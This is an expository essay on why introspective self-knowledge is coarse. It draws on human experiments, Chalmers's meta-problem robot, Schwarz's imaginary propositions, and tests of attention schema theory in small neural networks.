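
### What people report fairly well

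Confidence is among the best-studied things that people can report about themselves. In 2010 Stephen Fleming and colleagues asked 32 people to decide which of two brief displays contained a brighter-contrast patch, and to rate their confidence. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the chance that she was more confident in the right one ranged from about 55% to 75% across the group, counting ties as half. Confidence unrelated to accuracy would give 50%. The quiz player's "fairly sure" is therefore real but limited evidence that she is right.

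People can also know a good deal about how they choose. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of them, each person made 100 choices between rental homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or plot, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the person's choices. Reported and estimated weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. Many people had used only one attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but when the researchers excluded them the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

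Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and could earn money by describing them accurately, did worse than the person herself. This suggests that people were not just inferring their answers from their own behaviour. They were less accurate about *how* they had turned the weights they gave each attribute into a choice, such as whether they had considered only the most important attribute. That fits a self-model that keeps summaries of decisions but not the steps involved, although such shortcuts are also harder for researchers to detect in the choices, which would make people's reports seem less accurate than they were.

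The results don't contradict the stocking experiment, because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes people had in front of them and plausibly cared about, whereas Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences nobody would suspect. *People confabulate with high confidence* offers another way to reconcile such findings by linking confident invention to decisions based on weak internal evidence. In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, the psychologist Chater goes much further, arguing that we have no stable beliefs and desires to observe, so the mind improvises explanations when asked. His view makes it hard to explain how people chose consistently a hundred times and then described their priorities correctly.

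### What more detail would cost

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, or roughly 20 watts. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that computation in the cortex uses about 0.1 watts, while communication uses 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much. Communication here means sending electrical pulses along nerve fibres and releasing chemical signals to other neurons.

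A circuit in the visual cortex can use its own activity directly. But before a person can talk about that activity or plan around it, signals about it have to reach the parts of the brain that control speech, planning and memory, and they have to keep coming as the activity changes. Sending a summary reduces the number of signals needed. If the activity of a thousand neurons determines whether a shape looks like a face, sending the result and a level of confidence takes far fewer signals than sending the state of every neuron.

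Behaviour also conveys information slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that it expresses about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A fast typist, for example, produces about ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. The senses take in about a billion bits per second.

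At this rate of 10 bits per second, a person would need about fifty years to report which of the human cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons were firing at a single moment, assuming one bit per neuron. Identifying one of those neurons, however, takes about 34 bits, or 3.4 seconds. The limit on behaviour therefore rules out complete reports, but it does not rule out looking up a particular detail on demand.

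None of these figures measures the resources introspection uses. Levy and Calvert's estimate covers all communication in the cortex, most of which a brain without introspection would presumably also need. The neuroscientist Marcus Raichle has pointed out that demanding mental tasks typically raise the brain's energy use by less than 5%, so a moment of self-examination may use little more energy than daydreaming. Zheng and Meister's figure concerns what people express, and a brain might use plenty of information about itself that it never expresses. To measure the resources introspection uses, researchers would have to compare the energy use of similar brains with and without a particular self-monitoring pathway, including the energy needed to grow and maintain that pathway.

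More introspection may have bigger drawbacks than the energy it uses. Wegner argues that thinking about a mental operation while carrying it out is a second task that interferes with the first. He also cites the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Drew McDermott for the point that complete knowledge of an operation would include its outcome, so a mind can't completely know an operation that can still change.

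### The evolutionary argument

Natural selection plays the role for humans that the engineer played for the robot. An ancestor who knew she was thirsty could look for water. Knowing which neurons were signalling thirst would not have helped her do anything more about it. When knowing a detail has almost no benefit, using even a tiny amount of resources is enough for selection to work against it, so the argument doesn't depend on exactly how much introspection uses. But very small differences may be too weak for selection to act on, and what persists then depends on chance.

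The argument is weaker for the causes of choices, because knowing them could be useful. Nisbett and Wilson note that people who knew about the effect of position would try to correct for it. They make the same point about the bystander effect, the tendency to help someone in distress less often when more witnesses are present. But this knowledge would also be hard to get. To learn that position swayed her, a shopper would need to know what she would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order. That information might not be in any single state of her brain, so she might have to compare many choices to find it.

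The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applies the economy argument to the self-model as a whole. A mental representation is *transparent*, in his sense, if the earlier stages of processing that produced it are unavailable to attention. In *Précis* (2005), a summary of his book *Being No One*, he argues that transparency is a great advantage for an organism with limited time and neural resources. A person holding a sheet of paper experiences the paper, not the process in her brain that represents it. Likewise, she experiences the contents of her self-model simply as herself.

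Metzinger adds a regress argument like Brcic and Yampolskiy's, in which a system that modelled itself as modelling itself would start an endless chain of models. He hypothesises that transparent self-models evolved because they supplied useful information about the organism without starting this chain. On this account, there was no selection pressure for the self-model to represent itself as a model.

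This regress, too, is a problem only for a complete self-model. A brain could presumably label its self-model as a model using few extra resources, much as a map can have "this is a map" printed on it. The economy argument therefore depends on the label having no benefit, but Metzinger identifies one. People who recognise a mental state as a representation can consider that it might be wrong. They usually recognise their thoughts as representations, and sometimes their emotions, as when a betrayal reveals that trust was misplaced, but they experience their bodies as simply there. This is roughly what one would expect if the brain weighed the label's benefits against the resources it uses, since it is often useful to doubt a belief and seldom useful to doubt that one has hands. However, this explanation was made after the fact, and Metzinger measures neither the benefits nor the resources.

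Transparency also differs from distortion, because failing to represent the self-model as a model is an omission. Metzinger thinks this omission leads people to believe that they have or are selves, and he holds that no selves exist. Limited resources could explain the omission without showing that he is right about selves.

### Rival explanations

People may be ignorant of their own workings for reasons other than limited resources. Perhaps the necessary pathways never arose, so natural selection had no variation to act on. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people know their own beliefs and desires by mindreading, interpreting behaviour and circumstances as they do to understand others. The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel think that selection favoured some false beliefs about oneself because they help people deceive others. Dennett and the neuroscientist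 Chris Frith emphasise that self-reports are useful because of what other people learn from them. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of self-knowledge and ignorance.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Economy | Gaps where detail is useless or expensive, and fairly accurate summaries where they guide action |
| No pathway | Gaps in useful and useless matters alike |
| Mindreading | The same mistakes about oneself as about other people |
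| Self-deception | Flattering errors, which grow when there is someone to convince |
| Communication | Accuracy about what listeners need, and reasons that listeners will accept |

The evidence favours limited resources as the explanation for what people leave out when they introspect, though a missing pathway explains it almost as well. Mindreading and communication better explain the false reasons people give, and self-deception explains a narrower set of errors that flatter the people who make them.

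Limited resources and a missing pathway both predict that people can't introspect on their neurons at all, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Brain tissue doesn't even have pain receptors, which is why surgeons can operate on it while a patient is awake. Limited resources better explain why people have good access to hunger, thirst and confidence, all of which guide action. But people can't introspect how much energy a train of thought uses, as Kammerer and Frankish noted, and that might well be useful to know. A missing pathway explains this gap more easily.

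People seem to have at least some access to how they make choices. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with switched faces, but sometimes had an interviewer help people describe their choice in detail before they saw the switched face. With this help, people detected 80% of the switches. The interview may only have strengthened their memory of the face they had chosen. If it did more, then people could retrieve information about their choice when prompted but normally didn't bother to, as the argument from limited resources predicts.

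Mindreading fits the job-applicant experiment very well, because the readers made the same errors as the observers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar evidence from psychologist Alison Gopnik. Children who have just been tricked can't report their own earlier false belief until about the age at which they can attribute false beliefs to others. The study of homes and films looks like evidence against Carruthers, because people outperformed well-informed observers. He can reply that these people had extra evidence, since he allows that people can introspect their inner speech and mental images, which observers can't see.

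Mindreading is also compatible with limited resources, because a brain that can already interpret other people could use the same machinery on itself with few extra resources. It would then make the same kinds of mistakes about itself. Wegner makes a similar suggestion about the sense of will: we habitually treat minds as the origins of actions, so we see ourselves in the same way. In an experiment he ran with Thalia Wheatley, people heard the word "swan" around the time that someone else secretly steered their shared computer mouse to a picture of a swan. They felt that they had made the movement intentionally if they heard the word one or five seconds beforehand, but not if they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after. A shortage of resources alone might explain why people missed the cause of the movement, but it doesn't explain why they credited themselves with an action that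 someone else had controlled.

Self-deception has good experimental support where people have something to gain. In 2019 Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele gave people a difficult test and told half of them that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. That half became more overconfident, even in their private estimates. Separately raising people's confidence with misleadingly good feedback made them more persuasive. But a motive to persuade does not seem to explain why a shopper praises the weave of one of four identical pairs of stockings, or why people overestimate the sharpness of their vision, since neither error has an obvious use in persuading others.

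Communication explains why people give reasons that sound sensible to others, and why confidence is worth reporting. Bahador Bahrami, Frith and colleagues showed in 2010 that two people with similar eyesight judged faint visual differences better together than either did alone, provided they could talk. A simple model in which the two people shared how confident they were accounted for the improvement. Wegner similarly compares conscious intentions to a car's turn signals, which let others get out of the way.

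But communication can't be the only source of coarse self-knowledge. In 2001 Robert Hampton let rhesus monkeys decline a memory test in return for a guaranteed food they liked less than the prize for a right answer. They declined more often when they had forgotten the answer, and did better on tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. Monkeys don't discuss their memories with one another, so this simple summary of a mental state was useful to them for something other than communication.

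## A robot that reports the colours it sees

When people lack a piece of self-knowledge, we can't easily tell whether it would use too many resources or whether the necessary pathway never evolved. Chalmers avoids this difficulty by imagining an engineer who builds a robot to perceive the world, act on it and talk about it. The engineer can give the robot any self-knowledge that seems worth the resources. If a sensible design would lead the robot to say that its experiences are indescribable or hard to explain, limited resources may be part of the reason people say so too.

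### What the engineer builds

The robot needs to recognise surfaces by colour, perhaps to pick ripe tomatoes. A tomato's skin reflects a different fraction of the light at each wavelength. A laboratory instrument might record this as 31 numbers, one for every ten nanometres across most of the visible range. The robot's camera, like the human eye, has only three kinds of colour sensor, so it never receives those 31 numbers. In the kind of system Chalmers describes, vision codes the sensors' signals as a position on three axes, running from red to green, blue to yellow, and dark to bright.

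This code doesn't record which colours make up white light. Isaac Newton used prisms to show that sunlight is a mixture of all the colours of the rainbow, while a phone screen makes white by mixing just red, green and blue. The two lights are physically very different, but the robot could put both at the same point, midway along the two colour axes and high on the third. People also see white as one plain colour.

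The robot could instead store only which surfaces look alike, without assigning any of them a colour. Chalmers thinks this would be inefficient, and a rough count supports him. A hundred surfaces form 4,950 pairs, but giving each surface a position in a three-dimensional colour space takes only 300 numbers, from which the robot can work out any similarity it needs. It is therefore more efficient for vision to attribute a simple quality, such as redness, to every surface that affects it in a certain way. The code can be useful even if nothing in the world has that quality. The philosopher Richard Hall calls such qualities "dummy properties".

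The robot also needs to keep track of its own perceptual states. Under a red lamp, a white cup can send the camera the same light as a red cup in daylight. If the robot represents "I seem to see red" separately from "the cup is red", it can keep the first and give up the second when it notices the lamp. Seeing is a long causal process from the lamp to the cup to the robot's circuits, but the robot seldom needs the details. It can save resources by representing seeing as a simple relation between itself and a simple quality, red. Graziano similarly takes awareness to be a simplified model of attention.

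If someone asks the robot why it thinks there is a green object nearby, it can answer that it sees green. If they then ask how it knows that it sees green, it has no further reason to give, because the engineer gave it no access to the mechanism. Chalmers suggests that a robot that expects reasons for its claims would naturally take itself to know directly that it sees green.

### Sensory facts that describe nothing

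In *Imaginary Foundations*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) arrives at a similar design by asking how a robot should learn from its senses. His robot searches for things like mushrooms and stores a probability for each hypothesis about its surroundings. It shouldn't become certain of whatever it seems to see, since the light might be misleading. It also shouldn't assign the same probability to "red" every time a given signal arrives, because that would erase anything it had learned about the lighting.

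Suppose the robot looks at a tablecloth in a dim room and then looks again from the same spot. The second look should hardly change its beliefs, whereas a look from a different angle might change them a lot. But if the robot stores only facts about the tablecloth and the room, it has no record of the first signal, so it can't tell a repeated signal from a new one.

Schwarz's solution is to add a proposition for each kind of signal. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the matching proposition and adjusts its other beliefs accordingly. The added propositions can be bare tags, such as "A" or "B". He calls them *imaginary propositions*, by analogy with imaginary numbers, because they serve only to update the robot's beliefs about the world and don't describe the world themselves.

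In his example, the robot thinks the cloth is equally likely to be red, green or blue. It expects tag A with probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When A arrives, the robot multiplies each colour's starting probability by the probability of A given that colour:

- green: 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- red: 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24
- blue: 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24

These add up to 1/6, and dividing each by that total gives 1/2 for green and 1/4 each for red and blue. When the robot looks again from the same spot, it already expects A whatever the colour, so receiving A again changes these probabilities very little.

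The engineer could have used accurate descriptions of the electrical activity in the sensors instead of tags. *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* (Schwarz 2019) argues that this would be highly inefficient, and that it would not work for simpler creatures, such as our fairly recent ancestors, who couldn't represent the world in enough detail to identify every signal by its physical features. A camera with a million sensors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light, also has 10<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible patterns of activity, so the robot has to compress the signal into features such as edges, shapes and colours before using it to update its beliefs.

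The need to save resources explains why the tags contain no physical description, but not why the robot has tags at all, since they take up memory. It has them because they help it learn, just as the delivery robot tracked its battery because the reading was worth more than the resources it used.

Someone who didn't know about this design might be puzzled that looking at something makes a tag certain at once, when even complete information about the physical world may not. Schwarz applies this to the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. If Mary's mind used tags, she could know exactly what physical state a red object would put her in and still not know which tag would come with it. When she first saw red, she would become certain of a tag and seem to learn a fact missing from her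 physics, even if everything in her world was physical.

Clark, Friston and Wilkinson give a related account in *Bayesing qualia*. They treat the brain as an inference engine with many levels, and argue that such a brain may come to represent some of its mid-level conclusions as especially certain. Neither proposal shows that human brains work this way. Schwarz acknowledges that exact probability calculations are often intractable, so a brain could at best approximate his design.

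### A program that can't say what red is

*A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes a small program that tests a few such ideas. Buck Shlegeris wrote the code. A user gives the program colours as numbers from 0 to 255, with 20 standing for red. The program stores these numbers, but it answers questions using an automated theorem prover that can access only the sizes of the differences between them.

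| Topic | The program's judgment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the first and sixth colours match | Yes or no, correctly | The difference is either zero or not |
| Whether the first colour is more like the second or the third | The correct one | It can compare the two differences |
| Whether the fourth colour is "20" | "I don't know" | It has no access to the stored number |
| Whether another agent's colours could be inverted | They could be | The differences would be the same |
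| Whether an agent can be mistaken about its own experience | It can't | The programmers supplied a theory that implies this |

Inversion seems possible to the program because reversing the colour values leaves the differences between them unchanged. Suppose it has seen colours 20, 30 and 60, which differ by 10, 30 and 40. Another agent that saw 235, 225 and 195 in response to the same objects would find the same differences. The two agents would agree about which colours were alike, and neither could discover that the other's colours were reversed. People imagine something similar when they wonder whether a friend's experience of red is like their own experience of green.

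The program also judges that each colour has its own definite value, which it can't state. This is a simple version of the human idea that the redness of red can't be put into words. The program can't state the values because its programmers chose to keep the stored numbers from the theorem prover, not because it was short of memory. It therefore illustrates what can follow from coarse self-knowledge, but doesn't test whether limited resources produce it.

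The judgment about mistakes depends on a further assumption from Kammerer, who suggests that we think of an illusion as a state that affects us just as a correct perception would, although the thing we seem to perceive is absent. Being affected just as if we were correctly perceiving our own pain would involve being in pain, so an illusion of pain is contradictory on this conception. The programmers had to build this conception in separately because it doesn't follow from having access only to differences.

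Muehlhauser's list of judgments does not include the judgment that experience is non-physical or hard to explain. Armstrong thought that people go from failing to notice a feature of their minds to seeming to notice that it is absent. Shlegeris wanted to include this step, but found that the program's logic couldn't express it directly. Muehlhauser concluded that this kind of work would take more effort than he had expected, and that even five such mechanisms wouldn't be enough to show that a program could reproduce human consciousness in increasing detail. Chalmers thinks the program suggests a research programme. He also thinks it is a reason to be cautious about treating a machine's puzzlement over consciousness as evidence that it is conscious, since most people would deny that a program this simple has any experience.

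### From simple qualities to a puzzle

Nothing in the robot's design so far makes it think that its experiences are non-physical. Its colour code leaves out wavelengths but doesn't represent them as absent, just as a sheet over a woman's head doesn't usually make her look headless. Chalmers suggests that colours seem irreducible because the robot codes them separately from physical dimensions such as position. But it could code its battery charge separately too, and there is no obvious reason it would find that charge mysterious.

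The robot would have a reason to think its experience of red differs from the activity in its circuits if it believed that introspection reveals the full nature of its states. Chalmers calls this the sense of *revelation*. The robot could then argue that the experience is simple, because it finds no parts in it, whereas the activity in its circuits has many parts. Without that assumption, it could conclude only that it hadn't noticed any parts in the experience.

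The need to save resources might help to explain this assumption. Many databases treat any statement they don't contain as false, so they don't have to list every falsehood. Similarly, passengers assume there is no train at 3 a.m. if the timetable doesn't list one. A self-model that followed this rule would represent the system as lacking any property the model left out. However, this is only a possible mechanism, and there is no evidence that the brain uses it for introspection. It would also make the robot's beliefs seem non-physical, which leads to another of Chalmers's objections.

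People's knowledge of their own beliefs is about as coarse as their knowledge of their sensations. The quiz player can't say how her brain stores the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but she knows she has it without evidence from her own behaviour. Yet this belief doesn't puzzle people the way pain or the look of red does. If coarse, immediate self-knowledge were enough to create the puzzle, beliefs should create it too.

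One reply is that a self-model can represent a belief as a relation to a statement, such as "Canberra is the capital", whereas sensations require a new set of simple qualities. Chalmers points out that many philosophers reject this picture of sensation. On their view, when we see a leaf we are aware of greenness, which vision already attributes to the leaf, so introspection doesn't need to add another quality. He prefers to say that seeing, unlike believing, gives us a sense of *acquaintance*, of direct contact with the colour and with the experience itself. This describes the difference well, but he accepts that the sense of acquaintance still needs explaining.

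Schwarz's design suggests a more specific answer, because only signals from the senses have tags. Beliefs don't need them, since beliefs are among the things the tags help to update. If tags are the source of the puzzle, we should be puzzled by colours, sounds and pains but not by ordinary beliefs, which is roughly the pattern Chalmers describes.

Chalmers's remaining objection is that people doubt the reality of colours much more easily than the reality of experiences. Many readily accept that tomatoes lack the simple redness they appear to have, but few accept that nobody ever experiences red. If the robot's self-model attributes simple qualities to experiences just as its vision attributes them to tomatoes, the robot should find both equally easy to doubt. Kammerer's conception of illusion would explain the difference, because it allows for illusory colours but not illusory experiences.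 Chalmers replies that people also resist the claim that there are no conscious experiences, a claim that doesn't mention illusion.

Schwarz's design gives a better explanation here too. The robot becomes certain of the tag but only fairly confident about the tomato, so it can doubt the tomato's colour while remaining sure that it had a particular experience. But people may not be that certain about their experiences. After trying the playing-card test, many change their minds about how much of their visual field looks sharp. Certainty also doesn't always create a sense of direct contact, since someone can be certain that seven is odd without feeling acquainted with anything the way she feels acquainted with a pain.

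### Reasoning, culture and the hard problem

Even a robot that felt acquainted with red would have to do some reasoning before it found consciousness hard to explain. Its self-model contains "red" and "seeing", but nothing about physics. The robot would also need some idea of what physical explanations are like, and would have to notice that its experiences don't seem to fit. *Two Problems for Non-Inferentialist Views of the Meta-Problem* (2020) argues that the hard problem results from this kind of inference, and that introspection alone doesn't supply the ideas needed to state it. Chalmers allows that inference can play a part, but he gives more weight to judgments people make before any philosophical argument.

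If inference matters, puzzlement should depend partly on what else a person believes. In a survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 56% accepted that the mind is physical and 27% rejected this. The survey also asked about zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. Of those who answered, 36% thought zombies conceivable but impossible, 23% thought them possible, and 16% thought them inconceivable. These are considered opinions, and a philosopher who accepts physicalism may still find dualism somewhat intuitive. But Irvine (2019), in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem*, questions the common assumption that intuitions about the problem are more or less universal. Limits on memory and energy that affect every human brain can't by themselves explain why people disagree. Schwarz's account allows for disagreement, because he thinks a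 robot with tags is "not condemned to dualism". It could work out why it has an extra set of sensory propositions and decide that they don't correspond to an extra part of reality.

Suppose researchers filled all these gaps and explained every report people make about the mystery of consciousness. The philosopher Ben White (2020), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that this would still not solve the hard problem, because each of the main positions on it can accommodate such an explanation:

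- A dualist can say that non-physical experiences carry out some of the steps that lead to the reports.
- Someone who thinks consciousness is real and physical can identify it with the perceptual states that introspection represents, or with the introspective model itself.
- An illusionist who denies that consciousness exists can say that the self-model attributes qualities that nothing has.

White thinks we can't tell which explanation of a person's reports is correct without first deciding between these positions.

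Chalmers considers an argument that would break the stalemate in favour of illusionism. If we can fully explain our beliefs about consciousness without reference to consciousness, they could be true only by luck, so we aren't justified in holding them. He rejects this argument, partly because he thinks our acquaintance with experience justifies those beliefs whatever causes them. White replies that if two theories explain the same reports equally well, the reports don't count against either theory. He adds that introspection provides independent evidence that consciousness exists. Illusionists can fairly object that what people seem to find through introspection is exactly what illusionists propose to explain. But White's main point holds for the argument from limited resources, since a dualist and an illusionist can agree that the brain represents red as simple because detail would be wasteful.

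Economy explains well why the robot would use a few simple qualities and be unable to say much about them. It doesn't yet explain why the robot would think its view of itself is complete, or feel acquainted with its sensations but not its beliefs. Chalmers likewise describes his own account as in some respects closer to a detailed statement of what needs explaining than to an explanation. A better test than the Muehlhauser–Shlegeris program would be to train robots with different amounts of memory, without deciding in advance what they could know about themselves or exposing them to human talk about consciousness. If the robots with little memory came to describe their sensations as non-physical and those with plenty did not, that would strengthen the case for economy as the explanation.

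## Attention schema theory and its tests in neural networks

The colour-reporting robot treats seeing as a simple relation between itself and a colour. In his *attention schema theory*, the neuroscientist Graziano proposes that the brain similarly keeps a simplified model of its own attention, because animals need to control their attention, and that this model leads people to claim they are conscious. Researchers have tested parts of the theory on small neural networks, where they can add, remove or change a self-model in ways that nobody can in a person.

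### From controlling attention to claiming consciousness

The brain takes in far more information than it can process in depth, so signals compete, and those that win have a greater effect on memory, decisions and movement. Graziano uses "attention" for this whole competition. A sudden flash can win automatically, but a person can also steer the competition deliberately, for example by following one conversation in a noisy room.

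In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) compare steering attention to moving an arm. A brain could learn to reach for a cup by trying muscle forces and repeating those that work, but it does better with a *body schema*, a simplified model of the body's shape and position. Someone whose arm is numb and hidden from view has trouble moving it accurately, or even holding it still. Attention also moves and "grasps" things, so Graziano and Webb argue that the brain would control attention better with a model of it. They rely on the principle that a controller benefits from a model of what it controls, though the Conant–Ashby theorem supports only a weak form of that principle.

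An attention schema would represent where attention is, where it is likely to go next, and how it affects memory and behaviour. It would leave out neurons, synapses and the competition between signals, because the brain has "no functional use" for those details, as Graziano and Webb put it.

In *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, Graziano (2022) uses two principles to explain how this model leads to claims of consciousness. One is that any information that comes out of a brain must have been in it. If a woman believes there is an apple in front of her, her brain must contain information that represents an apple, even if she is hallucinating. Likewise, if she believes she is conscious, her brain must contain information that represents her as conscious, whether or not that information is correct.

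His other principle is that the brain's models are never accurate. Graziano thinks their simplicity is an advantage because the brain can compute a simple model quickly and with very little energy. White light is one of his examples, as it was for the robot. He concludes that the brain builds a simplified model of a real physical process inside it, and that people describe the process as the model represents it. Looking for a non-physical essence of experience is like seeing a police sketch and searching for a flat man made of graphite. But concluding from the sketch that there is no suspect would also be a mistake, so Graziano prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion".

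Graziano doesn't measure how much time or energy a more detailed model of attention would use. His best example of missing self-knowledge is blood flow, in *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024). Blood moves through the brain in a complex pattern, but nobody can look inward and report it. Neurons could in principle detect blood flow, so people could have evolved this ability, but apparently didn't. Graziano uses the example to show that something can be in a person's brain without her knowing about it.

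The example also shows that people can lack self-knowledge that seems possible, but it doesn't show why. The brain automatically sends more blood to active regions, so an ancestor who could feel this happening would probably have gained nothing. But a missing pathway would explain just as well why people can't feel it.

### Why the model seems to describe something non-physical

According to Graziano, a person whose attention schema contains nothing about neurons will claim to have a non-physical essence inside her. The objection to Armstrong's headless woman analogy applies here too. The body schema leaves out muscles, tendons and bones, yet people don't conclude that their arms are non-physical.

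Graziano and Webb have a partial answer. An arm has a definite position and a sharp outline, whereas attention is invisible and only vaguely located inside the head. A model of attention would therefore describe something with no tangible properties that can still affect what a person does. People can also look at their arms and correct their impressions of them, but they can't look at their attention. This explanation accounts for the difference better than missing detail does, though it depends on the nature of attention as well as on limited resources.

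Graziano also describes a case in which the brain adds a feature that doesn't exist. When people see a face staring at an object, their brains produce a weak motion signal, as if something were flowing from the eyes to the object. They don't notice the signal, but they become more likely to think the object will tip over. When experimenters added a hidden motion signal like this to pictures of several faces, it biased people's judgments about which face was paying most attention. A distorted model of attention might therefore be useful for tracking who is looking at what. Graziano suggests that evolution reused machinery for seeing motion, which may have taken fewer resources than building something new. But a distortion in people's models of others' attention doesn't show that their models of their own attention are distorted in the same way.

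The philosophers Krzysztof Dołęga and Joe Dewhurst have another explanation of why the model is so sparse. Their version of the theory, as summarised in *Bayesian theories of consciousness* (Rorot, 2021), starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. In this account, attention means giving more weight to signals that the brain expects to be reliable. To set those weights, the brain needs a model of how reliable different signals are, and this model serves as its attention schema.

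In this framework, a good model minimises a quantity called *free energy*:

free energy = complexity − accuracy

Suppose a detail would add three units of complexity to the attention schema and one unit of accuracy. Including it would raise free energy by two units, so the schema is better without it. Complex models use more memory, and they also risk overfitting. The world is partly random, so a model that fits every past fluctuation will fit noise as well as real patterns and make worse predictions. Dołęga and Dewhurst therefore think that any model of this kind must be sparse, and that this sparseness makes experience seem special and irreducible.

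This version of the argument could apply to a machine with plenty of memory, since too much detail can harm predictions even when storing it takes almost no resources. But it only gives a reason to leave out details that don't improve prediction enough, and some facts about a system's own machinery might improve it a lot. The same argument for simplicity applies to every model in the brain, including its models of arms and apples, so it can't by itself explain why people find only consciousness mysterious. Rorot adds that researchers disagree about whether brains actually minimise free energy or whether this is only a useful description.

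### Is attention what the brain is modelling?

Chalmers doubts that the brain is modelling attention when people claim to be conscious. One reason is that people seem to be aware of things they aren't attending to. For example, someone absorbed in a novel may also seem to be aware of the edges of the page and the hum of a fridge. Graziano can reply that attention comes in degrees, and that the reader is still attending slightly to the hum.

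In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano argues that whatever the model represents must be able to affect neurons, roughly resemble consciousness as people describe it, and change when their reports of consciousness change. Attention meets all three conditions. A driver who says she wasn't conscious of a road sign, for example, almost certainly paid it no attention.

But Graziano argues that other candidates meet these conditions too, including the *global workspace*, a proposed system that broadcasts selected information across the brain, and the degree to which the brain integrates information. He suggests that these and attention may all be partial descriptions of one process, the deep and selective processing of information in the cortex. If so, Chalmers's doubt matters less, but the close link between attention and reported consciousness is no longer evidence for attention in particular.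 The argument from limited resources doesn't depend on which candidate is right, because a simplified model of any of them would leave out the neurons.

The theory makes a testable prediction about attention. People sometimes attend to something without being aware of it. They report seeing nothing, but it still affects their responses. Graziano thinks that in these cases the attention schema has failed to register where attention is, so the person should have trouble controlling it.

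Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness* with a brief visual cue that appeared half a second before a target. The target could appear at the cue's location or slightly to one side, and on 70% of trials it appeared on the same side. People responded faster to targets at the cue's location, which shows that the cue drew their attention automatically. They also responded faster on the likely side than on the unlikely one, which shows that they had learned to shift their attention in that direction.

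When people didn't know that the cue predicted the target's location, both effects remained. When they weren't aware of the cue itself, it still drew their attention, but they were worse at shifting their attention to the likely side, as the theory predicts. However, a cue that people can't consciously see may also produce a weaker signal in the brain, which alone might make it harder to use. The experiment supports the claim that people have a model of their attention, but it doesn't test how detailed that model is.

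### Networks that track their own attention

Comparing an artificial network that has an attention schema with one that doesn't can show whether a self-model is useful. To show that a coarse self-model is good enough, researchers have to compare it with a more detailed one.

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, made the simpler comparison. They trained networks to catch a falling ball with a paddle at the bottom of a 10-by-10 grid. The ball changes direction at an unpredictable point. Random noise turns each square black half the time, which almost hides the ball, but a movable 3-by-3 "spotlight" is free of noise. The spotlight starts on the ball, and the network has to keep it there as the ball falls.

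The attention schema was a second 10 by 10 grid that showed only where the spotlight was, with no information about the ball or the spotlight's effect on noise. A network gained half a point for every step on which the spotlight covered the ball and lost half a point otherwise, with a maximum score of 5. After 150,000 training games, networks with the schema scored about 3.5, while those trained without it scored about 0.4. Switching off the schema after training also greatly reduced the score, but this is weaker evidence because a network that has learned to rely on an input usually does badly without it.

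The networks without a schema could in principle have worked out where the spotlight was, since the main grid contained a patch with no noise and they had a record of every earlier step in the game. They still did badly, apparently because this information was not in a form they could easily use. This supports Dennett's point that a system needs something extra before it can use information it already contains. But Wilterson and Graziano supplied the schema ready-made, so the networks used no resources to work out its contents. The experiment therefore measures how much a self-model helps the network, but not what it would take to build one. It also doesn't test whether a more detailed schema would have been better or worse.

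Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, came closer to testing coarseness. Their network played a similar game, but the second grid contained a black square that the network could move independently of the spotlight. They rewarded the network only for tracking and catching the ball, so it had to learn on its own that the square could help it keep track of the spotlight.

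| Version | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catching score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Network controls the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Same network, but the square moves at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Network trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Square always copies the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The network that controlled its own square did not make the square follow the spotlight exactly. To measure how much information the square carried, Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to guess which of 64 positions the spotlight was in. It was right 61% of the time from the square alone, compared with 40% when the square moved at random. It was right 60% of the time from the main grid alone and 81% of the time from both together, so the square added information to what was available from the grid. A network given an exact copy of the spotlight's position did no better overall than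 the one that controlled its own square, so this partial information was enough.

This result supports the premise that extra detail seldom improves what an agent does. But even the exact copy was very coarse, since it showed only the spotlight's location, not the activations that moved it. The network also couldn't have built a detailed self-model, because it had only a single square that it could move in three directions. And an exact copy used no more resources than a rough one, so the experiment doesn't show that networks drop detail to save resources.

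Piefke and colleagues also varied the noise. The square was most useful when noise turned each cell of the main grid black about half the time. When noise filled everything outside the spotlight, the spotlight was easy to see, so moving the square at random did little harm. The delivery robot's second gauge for overheating was of little use for the same reason. Yet the square still contained information about the spotlight even when the network hardly needed it. The training did not penalise useless self-knowledge, so there was no pressure to remove it.

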